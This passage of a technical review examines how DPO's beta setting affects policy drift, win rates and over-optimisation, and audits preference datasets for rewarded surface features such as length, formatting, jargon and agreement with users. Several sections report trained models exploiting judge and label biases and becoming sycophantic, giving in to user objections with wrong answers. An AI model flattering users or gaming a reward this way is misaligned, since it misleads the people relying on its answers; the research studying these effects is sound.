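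The wider sweep had between one and five runs at each beta. These measurements come from the epoch at which each policy best separated the held-out pairs:

| Beta | KL per token | Mean margin on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.003 | 0.99 | 152 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 |

One nat per token is a large drift. It means the policy gives a typical token in its own answers about 2.7 times the probability that the reference model gives it. The model that Ferrara and colleagues trained on human labels drifted about a thirtieth as far.

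The curve has the predicted shape, but the mean margin peaks at 152, where the formula gives about 460. Kruzhilov treats the formula as an upper limit for a single pair and multiplies it by about 0.35 to match the average. He also estimated tau from the same sweep, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be. At a beta of 0.001, which is in the dead zone, the formula allows no movement, but the policy drifted further than it did at 0.04.

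Those two runs had almost the same mean margin (28 and 29), but KL was nearly three times as high at the lower beta. KL also reflects changes in the policy's own answers that do little to separate the labelled pairs.

### What changes under AdamW

Most language-model training uses AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. AdamW divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients. If every gradient doubles, the divisor doubles too, and the step stays the same. The beta that multiplies the DPO gradient therefore cancels out. The original DPO runs used RMSprop, an older optimiser that rescales updates in a similar way, which may be one reason this effect of beta got little attention.

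The cancellation is incomplete because the divisor also contains a small constant, epsilon, usually $10^{-8}$. Write $h$ for the gradient without its leading beta, $m$ for the running average of $h$ and $v$ for the running average of $h^2$. With learning rate $\eta$, the size of the step is

$$\eta\,\frac{|m|}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon/\beta}.$$

When $\epsilon/\beta$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{v}$, beta has almost no effect on the step in this way. When $\epsilon/\beta$ is much larger, the step is proportional to beta again, as in plain gradient descent. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) describes the same breakdown for very small gradients in general.

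For DPO, the breakdown occurs at extremely low betas. Kruzhilov estimated from the logged gradients that epsilon halves the first steps at a beta of about 0.00000065 for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, and at about 0.00001 for Mamba-2, which has a different architecture, on a dataset of dialogues. At nine times those betas, epsilon shrinks them by 10%. Both thresholds fall by a factor of ten or more during training as the gradients grow, so the slowdown is worst at the start.

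His AdamW runs on UltraFeedback are consistent with the estimate. At a beta of 0.001, the policy clearly learned. At 0.000001 and below, the loss stayed near its starting value and KL close to zero for all six epochs. The default beta of 0.1 is thousands of times above either threshold, so AdamW runs with ordinary settings will not fall in this dead zone.

The beta inside the logistic function still matters under AdamW, but only once margins are large enough to bring the logistic factor well below 0.5. Suppose a short run ends with every margin between 0 and 20 nats. At a beta of 0.01, the factor stays between 0.45 and 0.5, and at 0.001 it stays between 0.495 and 0.5. The two runs therefore take nearly the same steps and should drift about equally far. In that range, the learning rate and the number of steps limit drift, and lowering beta further has little effect on it.

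### Why loss curves at different betas cannot be compared

The DPO loss depends only on the product of beta and the margin. A margin of 100 at a beta of 0.01 and a margin of 50 at a beta of 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, although the first policy has moved twice as far on that pair. A margin of 20 gives a loss of 0.13 at a beta of 0.1 but 0.68 at a beta of 0.001, so the second run looks as if it has barely started.

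Kruzhilov trained two sets of runs on UltraFeedback with plain gradient descent. One used a beta of 0.01, and the other used a beta of 0.02 with half the learning rate, so beta times the learning rate was the same in both. After six epochs, the average losses on held-out pairs were nearly equal, at 0.5210 and 0.5219, but KL was 0.81 nats per token in the first set and 0.28 in the second. Their length-controlled win rates differed by about 14 percentage points. In a similar comparison on HelpSteer3, with betas of 0.05 and 0.1, the losses again agreed closely while KL differed tenfold.

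The losses match because the run with the higher beta increases $\beta\Delta$ faster at first, then slows as its gradient shrinks, and the other run catches up. It isn't guaranteed to catch up. On the dialogue dataset, where the labels are noisier and both policies drifted more than one nat per token, the held-out losses differed by up to 0.03 early on.

Choosing beta by the lowest validation loss is therefore a mistake, because it can favour the policy that learned least. In one set of AdamW runs, the policy trained at a beta of 0.015 had the lowest DPO loss on held-out pairs. But when Kruzhilov scored every policy with the same formula, that policy was the worst at separating preferred from rejected answers. A fair comparison has to score every policy with one fixed beta, or report margins and KL directly.

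### A rescaled loss

Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by beta and shift it so that it starts at zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{norm}}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{norm}}}{\partial\Delta}=-\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

Dividing the loss by a positive constant and subtracting another does not change which policy minimises it. With the rescaled loss, the pull starts at one half for every beta, and beta only determines how soon it fades. Under the same stopping model, the final margin is $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}$, which always grows as beta falls. Loss values also become more informative. In one comparison, runs with betas of 0.01 and 0.02 had the same final training loss under the standard loss, but −17.5 and −9.0 under the rescaled loss.

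With plain gradient descent, the rescaled loss is equivalent to the standard loss with the learning rate divided by beta, so Kruzhilov doesn't claim that it trains better models. Over eight matched pairs of runs on HelpSteer3, he found no significant difference between the two losses in win rate or on an instruction-following test. Rescaling should change even less under AdamW at ordinary values of beta, because AdamW already cancels the factor of beta that rescaling removes.

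As beta approaches zero, the rescaled loss becomes $-\Delta/2$. Its gradient stays constant however large the margin grows, so nothing in the loss limits the margin. Kruzhilov found training at this extreme less stable than at any positive beta he tried. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues had tested essentially the same objective, which raises the log-probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones without any weighting. The resulting model's summaries of Reddit posts degenerated into the word "when" repeated dozens of times.

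In IPO, a DPO variant that sets a fixed target for each margin, beta affects step size in the opposite direction. The weight on each pair's gradient at the start of training is $1/\beta$, so under plain gradient descent, lowering beta tenfold makes the first updates ten times larger. The same change would make DPO's first updates ten times smaller.

### When a lower beta means more drift

A lower beta reliably produces more drift when the learning rate is the same, the runs are long enough for the pull to fade at the higher beta, and both betas are above the range where updates become too small. Kruzhilov's sweep met these conditions at betas of about 0.003 and above. A lower beta did not reliably produce more drift below the peak under plain gradient descent, or at betas around a millionth under AdamW. The pattern can also fail early in a run, while updates are still larger at the higher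 beta.

Under plain gradient descent, changing beta at a fixed learning rate changes both how far the policy would eventually go and how fast it gets there. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) quantifies this in a simplified model of DPO, where the best learning rate is proportional to $1/\beta^2$. One factor of $1/\beta$ compensates for the smaller gradient at low beta, and the other for the larger margin at the optimum, which also grows in proportion to $1/\beta$. AdamW corrects for the smaller gradient but not for the larger margin, so with the same learning rate and number of steps, a run at a low beta may still end further from its optimum than a run at a high beta.

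An undertrained policy can be mistaken for one restrained from exploiting label artifacts. If answers stay short at a very low beta, the policy may not have moved from the reference model. This is detectable from a KL divergence near zero, but not from the loss.

A better sweep tries several learning rates at each beta. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) did this for DPO with the Adam optimiser, combining six betas from 0.001 to 0.1 with up to four learning rates and measuring KL as well as quality. Even this grid may have been too narrow, because the best DPO run for both Llama models trained on UltraFeedback used the highest learning rate tried, and a higher one might have favoured a different beta.

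## Beta sweeps: win rate against drift from the reference

In a beta sweep, researchers train the same starting model several times, each time with a different value of beta, and compare the resulting policies. In most sweeps, the win rate climbs as the policy drifts from the reference model, reaches a peak and then drops. Researchers had measured this curve in RLHF before DPO existed.

### The curve in RLHF

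Tracing the curve in detail takes more human judgements than most teams can pay for, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a reward model. This 6-billion-parameter "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used the labels to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then trained a language model to score highly on a proxy. The proxy's score kept rising during training, while the gold model's score for the same answers rose and then fell.

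With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. The score is back at its starting value when $d$ is $e$ times as large, which means 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their peaks came later and higher. The formula fails very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

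Gao and colleagues ran most of these experiments without a KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score at a given drift but not the gold score. The penalty only made training settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against drift, much as early stopping would. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

The same drift can also bring very different gains with different methods. In best-of-n sampling, the model generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Choosing from 1,000 answers produces a drift of only 5.9 nats, and reinforcement learning needed far more drift for a comparable improvement. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a good measure of the amount of optimisation within one method, but a poor one for comparing methods.

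This design treats the gold model's scores as the truth, so a proxy can go wrong only by learning those scores inaccurately. If the gold model itself favored long answers, the experiment would count longer answers as better.

### DPO, IPO and SLiC on Reddit summaries

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues looked for the same curve in methods that have no separate reward model. They compared DPO with IPO and with SLiC, whose loss for a pair falls to zero once beta times the pair's margin reaches 1. They tested each method with seven betas on models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, an open family of language models, for a total of 63 combinations. They first trained each model to write summaries, then trained it for one epoch on 92,000 preference pairs from TL;DR. GPT-4 Turbo compared the policies' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the human-written ones in the dataset.

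With all three losses, win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. At low betas, most runs of the 6.9B model reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the epoch, then got worse as KL kept rising. An epoch was about 720 steps, and the learning rate warmed up over the first 150, so these runs peaked soon after warmup ended, if not before.

Smaller models did worse. At the same betas, the 1B model drifted much further than the larger ones and began to over-optimise almost at once. The 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimisation, and under IPO it showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size made little difference: policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL when trained against the same proxy. The results probably differ because a DPO policy also serves as its own reward model, so a bigger policy means a bigger reward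 model, and in the earlier experiments bigger reward models withstood more optimisation.

Rafailov and colleagues then fitted Gao's formula to their own results, with the win rate in place of the gold score. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as Gao's formula, so the data support a hump on a square-root scale without favouring either formula. The individual points are noisy, since a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points with 256 comparisons. The hump is more persuasive because the same pattern appeared when they trained Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness.

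The training statistics did not reveal the win rate's peak. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had little relation to the win rate. The probability of the preferred answers fell throughout training, while the win rate first improved and then got worse, so a falling probability was not a reliable warning sign.

### Why the win rate falls

The fall is puzzling because, in theory, if the judge shares the labellers' preferences and the policy is optimal for them, lowering beta can only raise the win rate. Lowering beta raises the optimal policy's average of any feature that covaries positively with the reward. An answer's chance of beating a fixed opponent is such a feature, because it increases with the reward under the Bradley–Terry model.

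A fall in win rate must therefore have another cause. The judge may disagree with the labellers, the learned score may be wrong for answers the data don't cover, or training may miss the optimum.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, ruled out the first possibility by using the same model as labeller and judge. They trained a judge model, relabelled two preference datasets with it, and used it to measure win rates. They also estimated the win rate that the optimal policy should achieve. DPO on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters roughly matched this estimate when beta was high but fell short when beta was low.

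They also explain how the loss can improve while the policy gets worse. An update can rank two answers in the dataset more accurately but also move probability towards bad answers that appear in no pair. The DPO loss depends only on the dataset, so it goes down even though the win rate also falls. Collecting new answers during training doesn't fully solve the problem, because the loss measures how well the policy predicts the labels, which can improve without the answers getting better.

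Rafailov and colleagues saw probability move this way in a toy problem. A small network chose one of three actions at each of three steps. It learned from three demonstrations and then from a single preference between two paths. At betas of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, all three losses tended to put substantial probability on paths outside that pair. The DPO results varied a lot between repeated runs, so the experiment gives little evidence about which beta is safest.

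They suggest a reason why low betas should be worse. A language model can be treated as assigning a value $Q$ to each possible next token, in which case the value of its current position is

$$\beta\log\sum_{\text{tokens}}e^{Q/\beta}.$$

As beta approaches zero, this expression approaches the largest $Q$. If the model overrates a token that the data never covered, that error can then determine the value of the whole position. A higher beta gives more weight to the other tokens. This is an interpretation of the results that was not tested separately.

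### Chat models on AlpacaEval

Liu and colleagues swept beta on two chat models with 7 billion parameters, one built on Mistral and the other, Tulu 2, on Llama 2. They trained both for up to three epochs on UltraFeedback and scored them by length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval.

| Beta | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained starting model | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
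| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | **10.46** |
| 0.01 | **16.25** | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate text |

Both models scored highest at betas well below the 0.1 that their original developers had used for DPO, but the exact optimum is less certain. If each of the roughly 800 comparisons is a simple win or loss, a score of 16% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the Mistral results at 0.01 and 0.02 are indistinguishable. Tulu 2's true score could be the same across the whole range from 0.1 to 0.02.

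As beta decreases, performance falls more steeply after its peak than it rose before it. Tulu 2 gained about one point as beta fell from 0.1 to 0.02. Halving beta to 0.01 lowered its score by 2.6 points, leaving it below its starting model, and halving beta again to 0.005 made its output unusable. A team that reuses the best beta from one sweep with slightly different data could easily end up with a beta that is too low.

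A lower beta also made the policies' plain probabilities agree with the labels more often. For Mistral, agreement on held-out pairs rose from about chance at a beta of 0.1 to 60.5% at 0.01 and 70.4% at 0.005. For Tulu 2, it reached 68% at 0.005, even though the model could no longer write properly at that setting. A model can recognise the better of two finished answers without being able to write one, because both answers are already fluent text and comparing them doesn't measure how much probability has shifted to gibberish.

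Changes in the probabilities of individual tokens may explain how the text breaks down. DPO somewhat lowered the probability of most tokens in the vocabulary and drastically changed that of a few. As beta fell, more tokens changed drastically. Liu and colleagues think this makes the policy unstable. Because a model continues from its own output, a few badly misjudged tokens can spoil everything that follows.

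The choice of beta can also determine which training method looks best. ORPO, a method without a reference model, had outperformed DPO in earlier comparisons. Liu and colleagues found that DPO outperformed ORPO when they used the best beta for DPO.

### Different losses, one curve

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed why a good beta for one loss may be a bad one for another. They treated DPO, IPO and SLiC as members of a family in which the loss for a pair with margin $\Delta$ is a convex function $f$ of $\beta\Delta$. When the margin is small and $f$ is smooth, the loss is approximately

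$$f(0)+f'(0)\,\beta\Delta+\tfrac{1}{2}f''(0)\,\beta^2\Delta^2.$$

Since $f'(0)$ is negative, the middle term favours a larger margin, while the last term penalises any movement away from zero. The strength of the penalty relative to the middle term depends on beta times $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$. That ratio is one half for DPO and 1 for the squared loss $(\beta\Delta-1)^2$, the version of IPO that both Tang and Rafailov used. Near the reference model, DPO therefore needs about twice the beta to match the hold of this squared loss, and about four times the beta to match Azar's original IPO loss.

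Tang and colleagues compared six losses from the family by training summarisation models with a wide range of betas. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used as the gold judge, scored the policies every 2,000 steps, up to 20,000.

For all six losses, win rate rose and then fell along nearly the same curve as KL from the reference increased, with peaks of similar height at similar KL. The best beta was around 1 for the squared loss and a truncated version of it, and around 10 for most of the others, including DPO. These figures use the 90th percentile of each beta's scores as an estimate of the best it could achieve at any point in training.

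The DPO runs at different betas also fell along a single curve of win rate against drift. At a beta of 0.01, the policy soon drifted far from the reference model and wrote poor summaries. At 100, it stayed too close to the reference to reach the highest win rate. At betas in between, a long run at a higher beta could reach about the same drift and win rate as a short run at a lower one. Gao's KL penalty behaved similarly. If this holds generally, lowering beta moves the policy further along a curve that the data and the model have largely fixed, and does not by itself improve the trade-off between quality and drift.

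However, drift is harder to predict at low betas. Tang and colleagues compared KL during training with the average squared margin on the dataset, which the last term of the approximation penalises. The two rose together when beta was high, but were much less closely related when beta was low and the policy moved far from its starting point.

### Sweeps on other tasks and newer models

Hugging Face's *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, one of the broader early comparisons, tested DPO, IPO and KTO on two 7B models. KTO is designed for answers marked individually as good or bad. Each method ran at a fixed learning rate with betas from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The team added 0.01 because it had found such a small value effective in some configurations. The grid has no values between 0.01 and 0.1, so it would miss an optimum like the 0.02 that Liu and colleagues found for Tulu 2.

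On some tasks, a higher beta works better throughout the range tested. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) trained a team of models to recognise sexist text, using separate preference pairs for individual members. Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the team's accuracy from 86.6% to 88.6% and reduced disagreement, a side effect of the original preference data, from 93.9% to 72.5%. Adding preference pairs shared by the whole team reduced disagreement much more, to 34.5%, and raised accuracy to 89.3%.

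*Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) found an even higher optimal beta. The policy had to decide when to stop looking up documents before ruling on a request for medical cover. Accuracy was 79.5% at a beta of 0.5 and about 92% at 3. The reference model had already learned the task well by imitation, and the paper credits the high beta with keeping the policy close to it. The chat models in Liu's sweep won only about 8% of their comparisons before DPO, so they had more to gain from moving away from their reference.

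Kruzhilov also measured AlpacaEval win rates for a newer chat model, Qwen3-4B. These used a different judge, Qwen2.5-14B, so they cannot be compared directly with those of Liu and colleagues.

*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) adds that the outcome can depend on how training arrived at a given beta. Two runs that took different paths to the same final value had measurably different results on fixed capability tests. The paper calls a larger beta "higher alignment pressure" and associates it with a weaker tie to the reference model, which is the reverse of what the DPO objective implies. Its descriptions of strong and weak pressure therefore need translating before anyone compares them with other sweeps.

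### Why the best beta differs

The best values for DPO in these experiments range from 0.01 to about 10.

| Study | Task | Measure | Best beta for DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Mistral | Following instructions | GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 0.01, with 0.02 almost equal |
| Liu and colleagues, Tulu 2 | Following instructions | GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 0.02 |
| Tang and colleagues | Summaries | Gold model, whole run | About 1 |
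| Tang and colleagues | Summaries | Gold model, 90th percentile | About 10 |
| Tang and colleagues | Summaries | PaLM 2 | 0.1 to 1 |
| *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* | Detecting sexism | Accuracy | 0.5, the highest tried |
| *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* | Retrieving documents | Accuracy | 3 |

Much of the spread probably comes from the amount of training. Rafailov and colleagues trained for about 720 steps at a learning rate of 0.0000005, while Tang and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps at 20 or 60 times that rate. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different models and perhaps different optimisers, but a policy that trains for so much longer can drift much further. It may need a beta of 1 or more to stay near the peak, while a short run at the same beta would barely move from the reference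 model.

The choice of checkpoint has a similar effect. At low betas, Rafailov's policies performed best in the first quarter of the epoch, so evaluating them then would favor a lower beta than evaluating them at the end. Liu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which may be a poor predictor of win rate. Some of their low-beta runs may have had a better policy at an earlier checkpoint. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate instead.

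The preference data also affect drift. A given beta constrains the policy less when labellers agree more. The data also affect how soon the policy starts producing answers that no preference pair covers, and a weaker starting model has more room to improve before that happens.

Even with all of this held fixed, the choice of measure can change which beta looks best. Tang and colleagues' three rows come from one summarisation task, and their two gold-model figures come from the same training runs. The first figure describes how well a beta does over the course of training, and the second describes how good its best checkpoints are. A high beta can look poor on the first measure because it takes a long time to reach its peak, even though that peak is no lower than those of other betas.

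A recommendation for beta is therefore hard to use without the learning rate, the number of steps and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. Tang's results show that the KL divergence at peak win rate transfers better than beta between similar losses on the same model and data. Applying it to another model would be a mistake, because Pythia 1B drifted much further than the larger Pythia models.

### What an AI judge cannot show

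Some of the differences in these sweeps are too small to interpret. The Interconnects newsletter article *RLHF progress* raises this problem with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10. Researchers often regard differences as small as those in one well-known hyperparameter search as noise, yet labs commonly just pick the highest score. Judging more answers reduces the noise but does not remove any bias in the judge.

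Suppose a policy wins 9% of its comparisons and then starts ending every answer with an offer of further help. If the judge favours such offers 60 to 40 between otherwise equal answers, the odds of winning rise by half and the win rate rises to about 13%. That gain is twice what Tulu 2 achieved at its best beta, though the answers are no better. Length control would remove little of it, because an offer of help adds only a sentence.

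Zhang and Ranganath defend win rate by proving that some form of it is the only measure that respects both the preferences in a dataset and how often a model produces each answer. But the proof takes the preferences as given. If the labellers like empty offers of help, a policy that makes more of them does better by this standard. Even if win rate is the right measure of how well a policy satisfies the labellers, it may not measure how useful the policy's answers are to a reader.

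This limits what the peak of a sweep can show about label artifacts. An artifact that the judge also favors raises the win rate, so it can keep growing all the way to the peak. The win rate falls only when flaws that the judge penalizes, such as incoherent text, outweigh the gains. The beta with the highest win rate may therefore already be low enough for the policy to exploit length or stock phrases heavily.

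## Audits of preference data: which surface features the labels reward

Some researchers look for label artifacts in the preference pairs themselves, because a judge who shares the labellers' tastes cannot detect these artifacts. These audits estimate how much a surface feature helps an answer win. Small effects matter because the optimal DPO policy raises the odds in the labels to the power 1/beta.

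### How an audit works

An auditor picks a feature and measures it in both answers of every pair. A script can count tokens, bullet points or bold phrases. For jargon or a confident tone, a reader, usually an AI model, judges which answer has more of it. The auditor sets aside pairs whose answers don't differ on the feature and counts how often the answer with more of it won. The log-odds of winning measure the feature's raw advantage.

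Suppose longer answers win 62% of the time in each of two invented datasets of 1,000 pairs, and an expert has checked every answer for accuracy. The 62% figure doesn't show an artifact on its own.

| The longer answer is | Pairs in A | Longer answer wins in A | Pairs in B | Longer answer wins in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 600 | 480 (80%) | 300 | 264 (88%) |
| Equally accurate | 200 | 100 (50%) | 400 | 260 (65%) |
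| Less accurate | 200 | 40 (20%) | 300 | 96 (32%) |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 620 (62%) | 1,000 | 620 (62%) |

The labellers in A care only about accuracy, and longer answers win because they are more often the accurate ones. The labellers in B also like length for its own sake. A logistic regression separates the two influences:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{answer 1 wins})}{P(\text{answer 2 wins})}=a\,(f_1-f_2)+b\,(q_1-q_2),$$

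where $f$ is the feature and $q$ is quality. The coefficient $a$ is the advantage the feature gives when quality is equal. Here it is zero in A and 0.62 in B. At a beta of 0.1, B's labels would make a long answer nearly 500 times as probable, relative to an equally accurate short one, as it was under the reference model.

Dataset A may be unsafe to train on, because a network that detects length more easily than accuracy may learn the raw 62% preference for length and write longer answers anyway.

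The regression also needs a measure of quality that doesn't share the labels' bias. If $q$ comes from an AI judge that favors long answers, part of the labels' preference for length ends up in $b$, and $a$ comes out too small.

### What voters and AI judges prefer

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, audited 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena. They used the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare the two answers in each conversation on a list of traits. A trait's "strength" is the share of all pairs in which the answer with more of the trait won, minus the share in which it lost. Pairs without a clear difference count as zero, so a strength of 0.16 means a 58 to 42 split if every pair differs, and a more lopsided split among the pairs that differ if some don't.

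| Trait of the answer | Strength in Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 |
| More verbose | 0.16 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 |
| More examples | 0.10 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 |
| Ends with a follow-up question | −0.03 |
| Admits limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| More avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| More concise | −0.09 |

Confidence and factual correctness were about equally associated with winning, and both less strongly than formatting and verbosity. The comparison is rough, because it is probably easier for Gemini to identify which answer has headings than which one is right. The analysis also does not control for quality, so Findeis and colleagues claim only correlation. Confident answers may win because they are more often correct, and answers that admit limitations may lose because some fail to answer the question.

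Annotators for PRISM, a dataset about controversial and value-laden topics, had similar preferences for verbosity, confidence and correctness to Arena voters, but favoured more polite and less casual language.

In a third dataset, MultiPref, experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same pairs. The strength of verbosity was 0.30 to 0.32 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The strength of structured formatting rose in the same order, from 0.22 to 0.29, and so did that of formal language, from 0.10 to 0.17. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI judges may follow simpler rules than experts. If so, replacing expert labels with cheaper ones increases the reward for style.

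*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested formatting more directly, on 30 pairs with one side in Markdown, the markup for headings, bullets and bold text. Two people chose the Markdown side in 57% of their 60 verdicts, which is within sampling error of an even split. Four of five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. That gap is large enough to take seriously even in a small study, but two people are too few to establish how much readers in general like Markdown.

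### Changing one feature at a time

A regression can control only for the qualities someone has measured. An alternative is to change the feature and ask people to judge again.

Higher-quality outputs in *JudgmentBench* (2026) tended to be longer. To separate length from quality, its researchers regenerated the weaker output in 300 comparisons to make it the longer of the two. They estimate that about 66% of the better outputs' original advantage over an even chance was associated with length. If the better output had originally won 80% of the time, for example, about 20 of the 30 points above chance would have been associated with length. But a longer version of a weak answer may also be a better one, and *JudgmentBench* doesn't treat the whole 66% as bias.

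Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each question to contain more of the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites. Because GPT-4o had edited both, any general effect of rewriting should largely cancel.

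Three people judged each pair. The same pairs went to four open reward models and to three commercial models acting as judges.

| Added feature | People preferred the version with it | Reward models preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |

People mostly disliked padding and jargon when the answers differed in no other way. The reward models scored padded answers higher, and jargon made little difference to their scores. They also scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time, and their choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of those pairs. Their results on structure were close to people's, with both strongly favoring lists. On sycophancy, the commercial judges were further from people's choices than the reward models were. They chose the more agreeable answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about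 half.

Each human percentage rests on about 90 pairs, so it could be off by ten points, but the gaps for length and jargon are larger than that. The rewrites are a more serious concern. In the paper's example of added length, a plain sentence about exercise becomes one about "muscular fortification" and "cardiovascular system functionality". People who rejected it may have objected to the pompous wording more than to the length. For vagueness, the human judges were three of the researchers, who knew what the study was about.

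Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer used a list, labellers preferred it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they preferred it 54.4% of the time, although people rejected jargon about four times in five when it was the only difference. The most likely explanation, as in Dataset A, is that answers with jargon tended to be better in other ways, but the two groups of labellers also differed.

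DPO training on these pairs would use the same raw odds. At a beta of 0.1, a 54.4% win rate for answers with jargon is enough to raise the share of answers containing it from half in the reference model to 85% in the optimal policy, provided training attributes those wins to the jargon itself.

To break the association, Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to contain more of the feature. After further training on these pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of the test pairs, down from 39.4%. Nearly all of the improvement came from jargon and vagueness. Disagreement over structure and sycophancy rose slightly, because the models had not overvalued either feature and the extra pairs made them undervalue both.

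### Agreement with the user

Agreement is harder to audit than length, because a good answer agrees with a user who is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI grader to assess both the users' claims and the answers to them. The grader scored each answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit endorsement). The study covered three sets of human judgements: votes from Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, and Community Alignment, in which annotators from five countries chose among four answers.

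| Dataset | More agreeable answer preferred | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable answer preferred | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak and say it is often largest where agreement is appropriate. When the user made a valid factual claim, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 4.1 in Community Alignment. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the gaps were 3.4 and −2.3 points, respectively. They conclude that these datasets reward agreement in particular situations and don't teach models to flatter users in general.

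Chatbot Arena fits this account less well. Its gap was 14.2 points for valid factual claims but 23.4 for invalid moral ones, the largest figure for any dataset in the paper's main breakdown. The gap also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones. In HH-RLHF, the gap was smaller when the stakes were higher. The three datasets differ in prompts and instructions as well as annotators, so the study cannot isolate the cause of the contrast.

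Whether the effect is "weak" also depends on beta. Ties make up much of each dataset and pull the gap towards zero. Among pairs that differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. If agreeableness alone explained these rates, an optimal policy with a beta of 0.1 and a reference model split evenly between the two answers would give the more agreeable one about 97% of the time after training on either of the first two datasets, and 73% after training on the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on any of the three.

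### A trait that no single pair reveals

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained models and traced their sycophancy to data that looked clean. They asked a model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to each answer with a remark such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after.

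The training data, Dolci-Instruct-DPO, contains about 260,000 pairs. Only 4% are multi-turn conversations. A user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs, and the assistant doesn't wrongly give in in any of them. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer endorsed a false premise, it was preferred 10.6% of the time. The labels therefore discourage sycophancy by the usual standards of an audit.

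The cause appears to be the way half of the pairs were made. A large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer in that half and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward that best explains such labels is

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_{\text{large}}(y|x)}{p_{\text{small}}(y|x)},$$

which is high for any answer that the large model is much likelier to write than the small one. DPO therefore moves the policy towards everything that distinguishes the large model from the small one. One such difference is that Qwen3-32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often.

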